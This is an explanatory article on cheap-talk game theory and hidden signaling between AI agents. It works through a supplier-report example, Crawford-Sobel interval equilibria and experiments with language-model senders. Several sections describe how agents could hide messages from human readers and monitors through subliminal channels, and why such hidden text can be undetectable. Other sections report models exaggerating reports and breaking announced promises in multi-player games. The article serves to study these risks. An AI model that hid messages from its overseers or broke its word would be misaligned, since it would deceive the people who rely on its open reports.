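# When communication among AI agents stays informative although hidden signaling is cheap

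## Senders, readers and hidden messages: the basic model

AI agents are programs that use language models to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Many now work in groups and coordinate by writing to one another. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a team of 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The agents claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work in a common database. The first attempts in an earlier project on the same theorem failed because the agents lost track of where the work stood, so such teams depend heavily on what their members write. Agents also deal with each other across markets. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI negotiators that agree binding contracts with suppliers, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach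 Deals Humans Can't* (2026). Researchers at the AI company Anthropic think it plausible that interactions between agents will outnumber those that involve people before anyone understands what makes interactions between agents go well (*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, 2026).

People also read and act on many of the messages AI agents send each other. If an agent can, with almost no effort, attach a second message that only another agent notices, other readers may no longer learn anything from the plain text. Working out when that happens requires both the economics of communication between parties with different interests and the part of cryptography that deals with concealed messages.

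### One report, two readers

Suppose a manufacturer needs a part by March 1. An AI agent investigates a supplier, learns whether it will deliver on time, and files a short report. A purchasing manager reads the report and decides whether to sign a contract. A second agent, which plans the factory's production, reads the same report and decides whether to build up a reserve of parts.

The first agent is the *sender*, and the *state* is the fact that it knows and its readers do not (here, on time or late). The *open message* is the content that every reader takes from the report. The *outside reader* is the manager, who relies on the open message and can read nothing else. A *hidden message* is any further content that only the planning agent, the *partner agent*, can read. In this theory, saying that an agent "wants" an outcome means that its behavior tends toward outcomes that its training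 or scoring favors, and implies nothing about inner life.

Suppose half of all suppliers are punctual. Signing with a punctual supplier earns the firm 2, signing with a late one costs it 4, and not signing earns 0. A manager who knows nothing more should not sign, because signing brings ½·2 − ½·4 = −1 on average. A manager with a truthful report signs only with punctual suppliers and earns ½·2 = 1 on average. The report is therefore worth 1 per supplier, if the manager has reason to believe it.

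### Cheap talk and costly signals

*Cheap talk* is communication that costs nothing to send, binds nobody and cannot be checked. Examples are the agent's sentence "this supplier delivers on time" and a note in the database of Martin's team that some approach looks hopeless. A signed contract is not cheap talk, because it binds the signers. A proof written in Lean, the language the team used, is not cheap talk either, because a computer checks every step.

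*Lecture 4* of Wolitzky's (2024) graduate course at MIT gives the formal version. The sender observes a state $\theta$, drawn with known probabilities $\mu(\theta)$, and picks a message $m$. The receiver sees $m$ but not $\theta$ and takes an action $a$. The sender's payoff is $u_S(a,\theta)$ and the receiver's is $u_R(a,\theta)$. This is called cheap talk because $m$ does not enter either payoff. The same messages are available in every state, so a sender with bad news can always write what a sender with good news would write.

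A *costly signal* is a message or act whose cost to the sender depends on what is true. A supplier sends one by accepting a large penalty for late delivery, because it pays the penalty only if it delivers late. The sender's payoff becomes $u_S(a,\theta) - c(m,\theta)$.

Signals don't have to be costly to be believed. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, call the contrary view a verbal confusion. Talk has no *direct* effect on payoffs, but people respond to it, and their responses affect everyone. In their example, Sally applies to a company called Rayco and knows whether her ability is high or low. Rayco has a demanding job that suits high ability and an undemanding one that suits low ability. If Sally is happiest in the job that suits her, she has no reason to lie about her ability, and Rayco believes her without a diploma or other costly proof. If instead the demanding job pays better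 and Sally wants it whatever her ability, she would say her ability is high in either case, so Rayco learns nothing from her claim.

Whether the supplier report is reliable also depends on how the firm scores the reporting agent. If the firm scores it on the firm's profit, the agent loses when the manager signs with a late supplier, so the manager can trust its report. If the firm scores it on the number of contracts signed, the agent has a motive to write "on time" about every supplier.

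### Equilibrium, separating and babbling

What a message conveys depends on how the sender chooses it and how the reader interprets it, and each of these depends on the other. The usual tool for analyzing this is an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies and beliefs in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Everyone driving on the right is an equilibrium, since a driver who switches sides alone does worse. An equilibrium with messages must meet three conditions. Every message the sender uses in a given state must be among its best choices in that state, given how the reader responds. The reader's response must be among the best available given the reader's beliefs. After any message the sender actually uses, those beliefs must follow from the sender's strategy by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities.

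In a *separating equilibrium* different states produce different messages, so the reader learns the state. The agent writes "on time" about punctual suppliers and "late" about late ones, and the manager acts accordingly. (In work on cheap talk the usual name is "fully revealing".) Write $a_R(\theta)$ for the action the reader would take on knowing that the state is $\theta$, and assume there is only one such best action in each state. As Wolitzky sets out, a separating equilibrium then exists exactly when

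$$u_S(a_R(\theta),\theta) \;\ge\; u_S(a_R(\theta'),\theta) \quad \text{for all } \theta, \theta'.$$

This condition means that the sender never gains when the reader mistakes one state for another. An agent scored on profit meets it, because passing off a late supplier as punctual earns it −4, while the truth earns it 0. An agent that earns 1 for each signature fails it, because the same deception earns it 1, while the truth earns it 0. With that agent, the report doesn't affect the manager's decision in any equilibrium. In many real cases, the sender's and reader's interests partly overlap. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that a sender in such cases can still convey a rough range for the state.

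In a *babbling equilibrium* messages are unrelated to the state and receivers ignore them: the agent writes "on time" about every supplier, and the manager skips the line. When talk is free, such an equilibrium always exists, however well the parties' interests agree. The proof is short. Let the sender pick its message by the same lottery $\sigma(m)$ in every state. A reader who sees $m$ and applies Bayes' rule gets

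$$P(\theta \mid m) = \frac{\mu(\theta)\,\sigma(m)}{\sum_{\theta'} \mu(\theta')\,\sigma(m)} = \mu(\theta),$$

which is what the reader believed beforehand. So the reader takes whichever action was best beforehand, call it $a_0$, and can treat messages outside the lottery in the same way. The sender then faces a reader who does $a_0$ no matter what. Its payoff is $u_S(a_0,\theta)$ whichever message it sends, and it cannot gain by switching to the truth or to anything else. Each side's behavior justifies the other's.

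The argument works only if the sender faces no penalty for any message, true or false. If false statements carried even a small penalty, a sender whose reader ignored everything would tell the truth to avoid it, and the reader would then have a reason to start listening.

People may not play a babbling equilibrium even when one exists. Farrell and Rabin call it absurd when Sally wants the job that suits her. People who share a language start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it, rather than treating "my ability is high" as noise from the start. But we cannot assume that people will play the most informative equilibrium either. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing, and she earns more if Rayco hires her as a manager before she reveals it. An equilibrium in which she reveals the task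 exists, but only if Rayco interprets everything she could say, including a refusal to answer, as naming one of the two tasks.

A babbling equilibrium exists even without hidden messages, so pointing to one doesn't show that hidden messages make open ones uninformative. Anyone making that claim has to show that the informative equilibria disappear or become implausible.

### Two prisoners and a warden

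The standard picture of a hidden message comes from Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, who published it in 1984. Two accomplices in separate prison cells can communicate only through messages that the warden's trustees carry. The warden allows this on condition that he can read everything. He agrees because he hopes to trick one prisoner into accepting a forged or altered message as the other's. The prisoners accept because they need to coordinate an escape. They insist on being able to authenticate messages, so that they can detect forgeries, and they look for a way to hide the plan in texts that seem innocent to the warden. Simmons called such a concealed route a subliminal channel. Hiding one message inside another is more generally called steganography.

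The prisoners' hidden message must give the warden no reason for suspicion. Encryption alone would not help them, because a warden who sees an encrypted message knows they are hiding something and can stop the exchange, even if he cannot read it.

Like the warden, the manager in the supplier case sees only the open text. The warden doesn't act on what the letters say, and he loses only if an escape plan gets past him. The manager, however, signs contracts based on the open message and loses 4 if it is false, even if no hidden plan succeeds. Cryptographers have mostly asked whether a hidden channel can exist and whether anyone can detect it. The theory of cheap talk addresses whether the open text remains worth believing.

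### What "undetectable" means

A single report cannot settle whether it hides something. Ordinary text is sometimes odd, and text with hidden content can look ordinary. The definition therefore compares whole populations of messages. Let $P(m)$ be the probability that an agent with nothing to hide writes message $m$, and $Q(m)$ the probability that an agent with a hidden message writes it. Hidden messages are *undetectable* when the two distributions match:

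$$Q(m) = P(m) \quad \text{for every } m.$$

Any test that looks only at the text then flags both populations at the same rate. If it flags 1 in 100 innocent reports, it also flags 1 in 100 reports with hidden messages, so a flag is no evidence of a hidden message. The partner agent can still read the hidden content because it has something the tester lacks, such as a shared secret. Weaker versions of the definition allow a small difference between $P$ and $Q$, or a difference that no feasible computation could detect.

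The definition assumes that somebody knows $P$. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out that this is an obstacle for language models. They focus mainly on the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers. To collect a sample of innocent reasoning, one must already know which texts are innocent, which is the problem the sample was supposed to solve. Normal text also differs from model to model, so a sample from one may be a poor standard for another. In practice, people resort to checking whether a text looks illegible or suspicious, but strange wording can be a harmless by-product of training. Anwar and colleagues propose looking instead at what a message enables its readers to do.

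Undetectability is a precisely defined property, but an outsider may be unable to test for it. A manager who finds nothing odd in a thousand reports has learned little about whether any of them carried a hidden message.

### When a hidden message is cheap

Calling a hidden message "cheap" can mean that it takes the sender little effort, is unlikely to be discovered, or barely reduces the quality of the open text. A scheme may be cheap in only some of these senses. For example, a crude scheme might be easy to use but also easy to spot, while a well-concealed one might force the sender to write worse reports.

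In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons describes a channel that carries $m$ bits of open content and $r$ bits of authentication, which protect the prisoners against the warden's forgeries. The sender and a chosen receiver can turn $l$ of those $r$ bits into a hidden channel. This reduces authentication to $r - l$ bits but leaves the open content intact, so a reader of the open text would notice no difference. With $r = 40$ and $l = 10$, the chance that a random forgery passes rises from about one in a trillion to about one in a billion. Under reasonable conditions, detecting that the hidden channel exists can be as hard as breaking the underlying cipher.

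The effort of hidden signaling still constrains language models. Anwar and colleagues review studies in which models could reason in simple codes when told to, but this ability weakened as the task got more complex. They describe these results as early signs, so the claim that hidden signaling takes almost no effort is better treated as an assumption worth exploring than as a description of every current agent.

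Calling a hidden message "cheap" means that it is easy to conceal. "Cheap talk" is a separate term for messages that are free to send, bind nobody and come without proof. Hidden messages are usually cheap talk too, so the planning agent has to consider why the reporting agent would want it to believe the hidden message, just as the manager has to with the open one. If the two agents have opposed interests, neither may have reason to believe the other, even over a perfectly secret channel.

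### Three separate questions

Discussions of hidden messages often conflate three questions. Does the outside reader learn anything about the state from the open message? Does the partner agent learn anything from the hidden message that the open one did not convey? Does the possibility of sending the hidden message change what the outside reader learns? Answering the third question requires comparing two situations that differ only in whether the sender can attach hidden content.

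The answers vary independently. Suppose the agent truthfully reports that a supplier will be late and adds a hidden message telling the planning agent that the delay will be three weeks. Both readers learn something, and the manager learns as much as he would have without the hidden message. The open reports of the agent that earns 1 for every signature were already uninformative. If that agent hides the real delivery date in a report for the planner, the manager loses no information, and removing the hidden message would not make the reports believable. A search for hidden messages therefore cannot prove that the open text is true or false, whether or not it finds one.

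The worrying case is when the open message was informative only because the planner also relied on it. Suppose the agent gains from signatures but loses heavily if the factory stands idle because it lacks parts. If both readers must get the same message, a lie to the manager also misleads the planner, so the agent may do better to tell the truth. Once the agent can inform the planner separately, it no longer has that reason to be honest. If the manager then rightly stops believing the reports, the result is an *information collapse*, in which an informative open message becomes one that readers rightly ignore. With the numbers used above, the firm then loses 1 per supplier.

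## How much a costless message can convey

In the supplier example, the delivery was either on time or late, and an agent that earned 1 per signature could convey nothing to the manager. But most reports concern matters of degree, and most senders share some of their readers' interests. Crawford and Sobel built the standard model of that situation. Its best-known version can be solved by hand to find exactly how much a single reader can learn from a costless message that the reader cannot check.

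### A model with partly shared interests

Suppose the firm has already signed, and the parts will arrive anywhere from 0 to 100 days late. The reporting agent learns the length of the delay and sends a report to the manager, who then decides how many days of slack to put in the production schedule. Too little slack leaves the factory idle and too much ties up money, so the manager wants slack equal to the delay. The agent's scoring penalizes an idle factory more than tied-up money, so the agent always wants 12 more days of slack than the manager does. The planning agent is not involved yet.

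Take 100 days as the unit. The state $\theta$ is then a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the manager's action $a$ is the amount of slack. The payoffs are

$$u_R = -(a-\theta)^2, \qquad u_S = -(a-\theta-b)^2.$$

The sender's *bias*, $b$, is the distance between the action the sender wants and the action best for the receiver. Here $b = 0.12$, and both sides know it. Neither payoff depends directly on the message, so this is cheap talk. Because losses grow with the square of the error, a manager who is unsure of the delay does best by choosing the average of the delays that remain possible.

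### Why exact figures fail

If the manager takes every figure at face value, an agent that wants 42 days of slack for a 30-day delay writes "42". If the manager subtracts 12 from every figure to correct for this, the agent writes "54". In general, as Farrell and Rabin point out, if the reader subtracts $c$, the sender adds $b + c$, where $b$ is the extra slack it wants (here 12 days), so no fixed discount makes exact figures trustworthy.

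The condition for a separating equilibrium gives the same answer and shows which lies would benefit the agent. If the manager believed exact reports, the agent would lose $b^2$ by telling the truth and $(\theta'-\theta-b)^2$ by reporting state $\theta$ as $\theta'$. The lie is better whenever $\theta'$ lies between $\theta$ and $\theta + 2b$, so any positive bias rules out full honesty. With a delay of 30 days, for example, the agent would rather have the manager believe any figure between 30 and 54 than the truth. It would prefer the truth to a report of 60, because 60 is further than 30 from the 42 days it wants.

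### Why ranges work

An agent that gains only from small exaggerations will tell the truth if the only exaggerations available are large. Farrell and Rabin use this to explain the flaw in the pessimistic argument about discounts, which assumes that a message must have a precise meaning. If the manager draws only one of a few conclusions from a report, the next conclusion up may be too far above the truth for the agent to gain by lying.

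The same reasoning shows that messages can convey little more than which range the state is in. Take two neighboring actions $a < a'$ that the manager chooses in some equilibrium. The agent prefers whichever is closer to $\theta + b$, so it switches from one to the other at the state $\theta^*$ where $\theta^* + b = (a+a')/2$. Only states up to $\theta^*$ lead to $a$, and $a$ is their average, so $a \le \theta^*$. Substituting gives $a' - a \ge 2b$. Only finitely many actions at least $2b$ apart fit between 0 and 1, and the states that lead to each action form an interval. Crawford and Sobel proved the interval result for a much wider class of payoffs and probabilities. Their theorem was correct, but the proof contained errors, which *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) repaired.

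To find the intervals, write the cuts between them as $0 = t_0 < t_1 < \dots < t_N = 1$. A manager who learns only that the state lies between $t_{j-1}$ and $t_j$ chooses the midpoint, $a_j = (t_{j-1}+t_j)/2$. At the cut $t_j$ the agent must be indifferent between $a_j$ and $a_{j+1}$. If it strictly preferred the higher action there, it would also prefer it in states just below the cut, and would misreport them. Indifference means that the agent's ideal action lies exactly halfway between the two:

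$$t_j + b = \frac{a_j + a_{j+1}}{2} = \frac{t_{j-1} + 2t_j + t_{j+1}}{4}.$$

Rearranging gives

$$t_{j+1} - t_j = (t_j - t_{j-1}) + 4b.$$

Each interval is $4b$ longer than the one before. Indifference at the cuts also keeps the agent honest everywhere else, because its ideal action is closer to the lower action below a cut and to the higher action above it.

In this equilibrium, an agent that wants extra slack can therefore report a short delay quite exactly, since it has little reason to understate. Its reports of long delays each cover a wide range of possible delays.

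### How the bias limits the number of intervals

Let $\ell_1$ be the length of the first interval. The $N$ lengths must add up to 1:

$$N\ell_1 + 4b\,(0 + 1 + \dots + (N-1)) = N\ell_1 + 2bN(N-1) = 1.$$

Since $\ell_1$ has to be positive, $N$ intervals are possible only if $N(N-1) < 1/(2b)$. The largest such $N$ is

$$N^* = \left\lceil -\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\sqrt{1 + 2/b}\, \right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

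An equilibrium with two intervals requires $b < 1/4$. When $b$ is 1/4 or more, the only equilibrium is babbling, with one interval that covers every state. The reason is clearest for the agent with the best news, whose supplier is exactly on time. At $b = 1/4$ the bias is 25 days, so this agent wants 25 days of slack. A manager who has learned nothing allows 50, and a manager who knows the truth allows 0. Both are 25 days off, so the agent gains nothing by proving that there is no delay.

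With the bias of 12 days, the formula gives $N^* = 2$. The first interval has length $(1 - 2\cdot 0.12\cdot 2)/2 = 0.26$ and the second has length 0.74. In effect, the agent can say "under 26 days" or "over 26 days", and the manager responds with 13 or 63 days of slack. At a delay of exactly 26 days, the agent prefers 38 days of slack, which is 25 days from either response. At a delay of 20 days, it prefers 32, which is closer to 13 than to 63, so it reports "under 26 days".

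Within an interval of length $\ell$ the manager's expected squared error is $\ell^2/12$, and the state falls in that interval with probability $\ell$. The expected loss is therefore

$$\frac{0.26^3 + 0.74^3}{12} \approx 0.035,$$

against $1/12 \approx 0.083$ under babbling. A message with only two possible meanings removes more than half of the loss. In days, the typical (root-mean-square) error falls from about 29 to about 19.

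The agent's bias also hurts the agent. Its expected loss is always the manager's plus $b^2$, which comes to about 0.050 here, and it would be only 0.014 if the manager knew every delay exactly. The agent would therefore gain on average by committing to exact honesty, but cheap talk by definition doesn't allow such a commitment. The manager would lose only $b^2 \approx 0.014$ by letting the agent set the slack. Most of the loss in this example comes from missing information rather than from the extra 12 days.

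*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) puts language models in the sender's role and calculates the most informative equilibrium for four biases. The last row of the table adds the babbling case.

| Bias $b$ | Intervals | Cuts between them | Manager's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.0033 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010, 0.180, 0.510 | 0.0132 |
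| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 0.0263 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260 | 0.0352 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.0833 |

The counts slightly overstate what the manager learns. At $b = 0.08$, the lowest of the three intervals covers only about 1% of states, so the manager nearly always receives one of the other two messages. The loss is a better measure, and for small biases it is close to $b/3$.

With one listener, the alignment of interests limits how much a costless message can convey. Reports from an agent with a bias of 0.3 are useless to the manager even if the agent has no hidden channel. A second listener can change the sender's incentives, but analyzing that case requires a different model.

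The ceiling also depends on every message arriving intact. Blume, Board and Kawamura found in *Noisy talk* that a small amount of random error in the channel can raise welfare in this model at almost every bias. Error can help because a manager who knows that "short delay" may be a garbled "long delay" allows a little more slack after reading it, so the agent is more willing to report a short delay.

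### Which equilibrium to expect

The table lists the best case for each bias. Crawford and Sobel showed that equilibria also exist with every smaller number of intervals, down to one, so a bias of 0.01 allows seven equilibria. If the manager draws only two conclusions from reports, however the agent words them, the agent cannot gain by making finer distinctions, and the manager has none to respond to.

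Some of this multiplicity is harmless. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) note in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* that French and Polish speakers use different words for the color of a white house, which doesn't matter as long as their listeners know the language. Equilibria can also differ in which states lead to which actions, and those differences do matter.

The usual argument for the most informative equilibrium is that both sides prefer it. Crawford and Sobel proved this on average, before the sender learns the state. In *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008) don't find this argument compelling, because the sender speaks after learning the state, when it may prefer a different equilibrium. With the 12-day bias and a delay of 38 days, the agent wants exactly 50 days of slack. Babbling gives it 50 and the two-interval equilibrium gives it 63,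 so it prefers babbling.

Game theorists often rule out implausible equilibria by restricting what a reader may infer from a message that nobody is expected to send. This doesn't work for costless messages, because a sender can choose at random among messages that mean the same thing, so that every possible message is sometimes sent. No message is then unexpected, and the restrictions never apply.

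Chen and colleagues propose a condition called "no incentive to separate". It requires that the sender in the lowest state do at least as well in equilibrium as it would by proving the state. The condition is mild, since a sender that wants the manager to think the delay is longer has no obvious reason to feign the shortest one. With the 12-day bias, an agent facing no delay wants 12 days of slack. Babbling fails the condition because it gives the agent 50 days, which is further from 12 than the 0 days it would get by proving the truth. The two-interval equilibrium gives it 13 days and passes.

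In the uniform model, exactly one equilibrium satisfies the condition for each bias $b$. In the lowest state, the equilibrium action is $\ell_1/2$ and the sender's ideal action is $b$, so the sender likes the equilibrium action at least as much as 0 exactly when $\ell_1 \le 4b$. By the formula for $\ell_1$, an equilibrium with one more interval exists exactly when $\ell_1 > 4b$. So only the equilibrium with the most intervals satisfies the condition.

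Chen and colleagues also derive the condition by slightly altering pure cheap talk, for instance by adding a small chance that the sender is simply honest and a small chance that the reader is simply credulous, or by adding a tiny penalty for lying. If higher states never lead to lower messages, the equilibria of these altered games approach ones that meet the condition as the alteration shrinks to zero. Kartik (2005), in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, derives the same condition by letting the sender destroy a little money along with its message, then reducing the amount to zero. That argument needs a strong restriction on what the reader may infer, and Kartik advises caution in using it to choose among equilibria.

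Learning can also lead to this equilibrium. Gordon and colleagues assume that messages have a natural order which both sides respect, so that "long delay" never leads to less slack than "short delay". Suppose the agent with the 12-day bias starts by using the two phrases honestly, with the cut between them at 50 days. The manager responds with 25 and 75 days of slack. The agent's best reply is to say "long delay" from 38 days upward, because at 38 it wants 50 days of slack, which is halfway between 25 and 75. The manager adjusts to 19 and 69, and the agent moves the cut to 32. If the current cut is $t$ days, the next one is $t/2 + 13$, so the cut moves to 29, then 27.5, and eventually settles at 26.

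The cut also reaches 26 when the process starts from babbling. If the agent always says "long delay" and the manager would take an unexpected "short delay" to mean no delay at all, the cut moves from 0 to 13, then to 19.5, and on up to 26. Gordon and colleagues proved that this kind of adjustment leads to the most informative equilibrium under a regularity condition that the uniform model meets. By the end, the agent's words are inflated, with "long delay" covering a delay of four weeks.

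These arguments make the most informative equilibrium a reasonable guess when the two sides share a language and have had time to adjust. But each requires an assumption beyond equilibrium, so it is safest to treat the interval count as an upper limit.

### Credible new messages

*Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games* (Farrell, 1993) starts from the fact that people can say something new and be understood. Farrell calls such an unexpected message a *neologism*. Suppose the sender departs from the equilibrium and announces that the state lies in some set. The announcement is credible if the set contains exactly the states in which the sender would gain from being believed. An equilibrium is *neologism-proof* if no neologism is credible.

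Babbling fails the test when the bias is 12 days. The manager is allowing 50 days of slack, and the agent writes, "Ignore my usual reports. This delay really is under 17 days." A manager who believes this allows about 9 days. The agent prefers 9 days to 50 only if its ideal is below about 29, which means the delay is below about 17. So the agent gains from the statement only when it is true, which gives the manager good reason to believe it.

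The two-interval equilibrium also fails Farrell's test. Suppose the agent announces that the delay is over 59 days. If the manager believes this and allows about 80 days instead of 63, the agent gains exactly when the delay is over 59 days. But the manager can't come to rely on this third message, because no equilibrium at this bias has three messages. Chen and colleagues report that whenever the uniform model has more than one equilibrium, none of them passes the test. The test explains well why babbling is fragile, but it often yields no prediction.

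People seem to respond to this kind of credibility. *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games* (Lai and Lim, 2018) tested Farrell's idea in laboratory games. Participants played a fully revealing equilibrium more often when it was neologism-proof. The credibility of the available neologism predicted how senders departed from an equilibrium, and receivers' behavior indicated that they understood why.

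### Finding informative equilibria in general

The uniform model has a formula because its states lie on a line and the bias is the same everywhere. Real agents may face many unrelated states and possible actions, with payoffs that follow no such pattern. In *Algorithmic Cheap Talk*, Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2024) studied how hard it is to find equilibria in such cases. Babbling is always an equilibrium, but deciding whether any equilibrium gives the receiver more than babbling does is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a fast general method for it. Getting within a certain fixed distance of the sender's best equilibrium payoff is NP-hard, meaning at least as difficult as any NP-complete problem. So a firm may know every payoff of its agent and its manager and still be unable to work out whether the agent's reports can help the manager.

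The difficulty disappears when there are few states, or when the receiver has only two actions. Babichenko and colleagues showed that with two actions, the sender's best equilibrium is either babbling or one in which the sender recommends the action it prefers in each state and the receiver follows the advice.

The manager's original decision, whether to sign, is of this kind, so a firm can check it directly. Suppose the firm stops rewarding every signature and instead scores the agent so that it wants to sign with all the punctual suppliers and only a third of the late ones. Half of all suppliers are punctual, and a sixth are late ones that the agent recommends anyway. Following the advice earns the firm ½·2 − ⅙·4 = ⅓ per supplier. This is less than the 1 it would earn from truthful reports, but more than it would earn if the manager ignored the advice.

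## How language models behave when talk is free

The interval equilibria describe a sender and a reader who have fully adjusted to each other. Language models learn their behavior from human text and from training on other tasks, so they may behave quite differently. Researchers have tested them in games where a model reports a fact that the reader cannot see, and in games where it announces what it is about to do. Models reveal far more about facts than any equilibrium allows, but in one large experiment they broke more than half of their promises.

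### Programs that learned the game from scratch

The results closest to the theory come from programs with no language. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) had two programs, a sender and a reader, learn Crawford and Sobel's game by trial and error. The state had six possible values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and the sender had six symbols with no initial meaning. Each program kept a running estimate of the reward from each choice, usually picked the choice with the highest estimate, and experimented less over time. Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias between 0 and 0.5.

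Most simulations ended in an equilibrium or very close to one, with each symbol standing for a range of neighboring states. The reader learned less as the bias grew. For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the programs reached either the most informative equilibrium or the second most informative one. Above 0.3, this version of the game has only the babbling equilibrium.

At small biases the programs did worse than they could have. A sender gains only from lies smaller than twice its bias, and with states 0.2 apart the smallest possible lie is 0.2. Exact honesty is therefore an equilibrium at any bias below 0.1, but the programs reached it only when the bias was almost zero. So learning from payoffs can leave a reader with less information than the honest equilibrium would. Programs that experimented for longer came closer to the best equilibrium.

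### Advisers that reveal almost everything

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight language models play the sender without training in the game. The prompt gave the exact state, the bias and what each side wanted, and asked for one short message. One version of the prompt was neutral, another told the model to maximize its own payoff, and a third stressed accuracy and honesty. The researchers originally planned to test GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B, and later added four reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. Including some further tests, they made 39,569 calls to the models.

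The reader was a statistical procedure that learned from a model's other messages which states tend to go with which messages, and then estimated the state behind each message. To measure how much information the reader got, Hasani Balyani and colleagues divided the scale from 0 to 1 into 20 equal bins. Their *normalized information* is the share of the uncertainty about the bin that a message removes, so it is 1 if the message identifies the bin and 0 if the message gives no information about it.

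| Bias | Information in the models' messages | Information in the best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.960 | 0.529 |
| 0.04 | 0.907 | 0.327 |
| 0.08 | 0.852 | 0.221 |
| 0.12 | 0.815 | 0.183 |

These averages exclude Llama-3.3-70B because 16.4% of its replies broke the required format, above the 10% limit the team had set in advance.

The models stated the true value plus their bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the numbers they wrote were within 0.002 of that sum. In the delay example, the agent writes "42" for a 30-day delay, and a manager who knows the rule subtracts 12. A sender that followed this rule exactly would lose no information, so the decline at larger biases must come from messages that depart from the rule or from errors by the statistical reader.

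The number is informative but not quite honest, since it is not the true state, and the prompt that stressed honesty made almost no difference. It is not clearly a lie either, because no prompt specified what a number should stand for. A bare "0.42" could be an inflated report of the state or an open request for the action the sender wants.

The strategy is also not an equilibrium, because a sender who knows its claims will be discounted has reason to exaggerate more. The models took the first step of that escalation, and the game ended there. Exaggerating more would not have helped them, because the statistical reader learned each model's habits and could undo any fixed exaggeration. Full revelation is the sender's best policy against such a reader, because the reader's errors also hurt the sender. The design in effect gave the sender the power to commit, which senders in cheap talk normally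 lack. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show what models would do where vagueness benefits the sender.

A manager who naively takes "42" at face value also does fairly well here, since this amounts to letting the agent set the slack.

### What a hint changed

The models might have revealed so much because they couldn't work out the equilibrium. To test this, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models that equilibrium messages name intervals, and gave them the number of intervals. As a control, they also tried a number two higher than the correct one, for which no equilibrium exists. The ranges below cover the four positive biases.

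| Model | States a correct interval after the right hint | States a correct interval despite the wrong hint |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84–99% | 9–35% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65–80% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27–64% | 0–1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 20–45% | 0–1% |
| The four other models | under 1% | under 1% |

The reasoning models can produce the equilibrium messages with help, but not unprompted. Only Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes overrode the wrong hint, which suggests that it was computing something. GPT-5.5 mostly complied with labels such as "Interval 9", so it may just produce as many intervals as the prompt mentions. The interval formula is also standard enough that all of these models have probably seen it in training. Following the hint raised the sender's loss in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias.

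The team's first analysis of these data reversed the result because its software took the first number in each message and fitted a single line from those numbers to the states. This works when every message is a bare number. But after the hint, GPT-5.5 wrote "Interval 7" in some messages and gave a range, such as 0.51 to 0.74, in others, and the software put 7 and 0.51 on the same scale. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the seven equilibrium intervals correctly in 80% of its messages, yet the software scored it as a sender with two intervals and an information value of 0.17. When the team decoded each type of message separately, the value rose to 0.54, close to the equilibrium value of 0.53.

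Another decoder, which compared messages by their general meaning, couldn't recover the value of a written number and made almost full revelation look like babbling. No check inside the software would have revealed the main error. Hasani Balyani and colleagues found it by looking for correct intervals in the raw text, a check they now consider essential. Their trouble also illustrates that how much an open message conveys depends on whether its reader knows how the sender uses words.

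### Promises that someone else made

A promise is about the sender's own next move, unlike an adviser's report of a fact it can't change. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six standard games with groups of three to five players. Each player announced an action, then privately chose one that didn't have to match.

One of the games is the diner's dilemma, in which a group splits a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish gives 10 in enjoyment and costs 8, while a cheap dish gives 5 and costs 2. With five diners, switching to the expensive dish adds 5 in enjoyment and only 1.2 to the diner's share of the bill. Each diner gains by switching, but if all five switch, each ends up with a net 2 instead of 3.

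The models departed from the announced action in 56.6% of scenarios, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. But they had not chosen their announcements. The experimenters went through every combination of announcements, told the model which action it had "publicly announced", instructed it to maximize its payout and asked what it would do. This gave every model the same opportunities to deviate, but it makes the 56.6% figure hard to interpret.

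An agent that ignores its assigned announcement completely breaks half of its promises in the three games with two actions and five sixths of them in the three games with six actions, which averages 66.7%. GPT-5-mini scored exactly 66.7% at every group size, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash came close. The overall average is lower, so the assigned promises had some effect. Qwen3-30B, for instance, kept every promise in a game about contributions to a shared pool. Mostly, though, the rate of broken promises shows that these models don't treat announcements they didn't choose as binding, which is weak evidence of an intention to deceive.

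Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the models' written reasoning in 20,428 cases of broken promises for signs that the model knew it was breaking its word. For most models, such signs were usually absent. When breaking a promise would raise a model's payoff, models broke it 72.9% of the time on average if this didn't hurt the group, and 38.4% of the time if it did.

### Promises that the models chose

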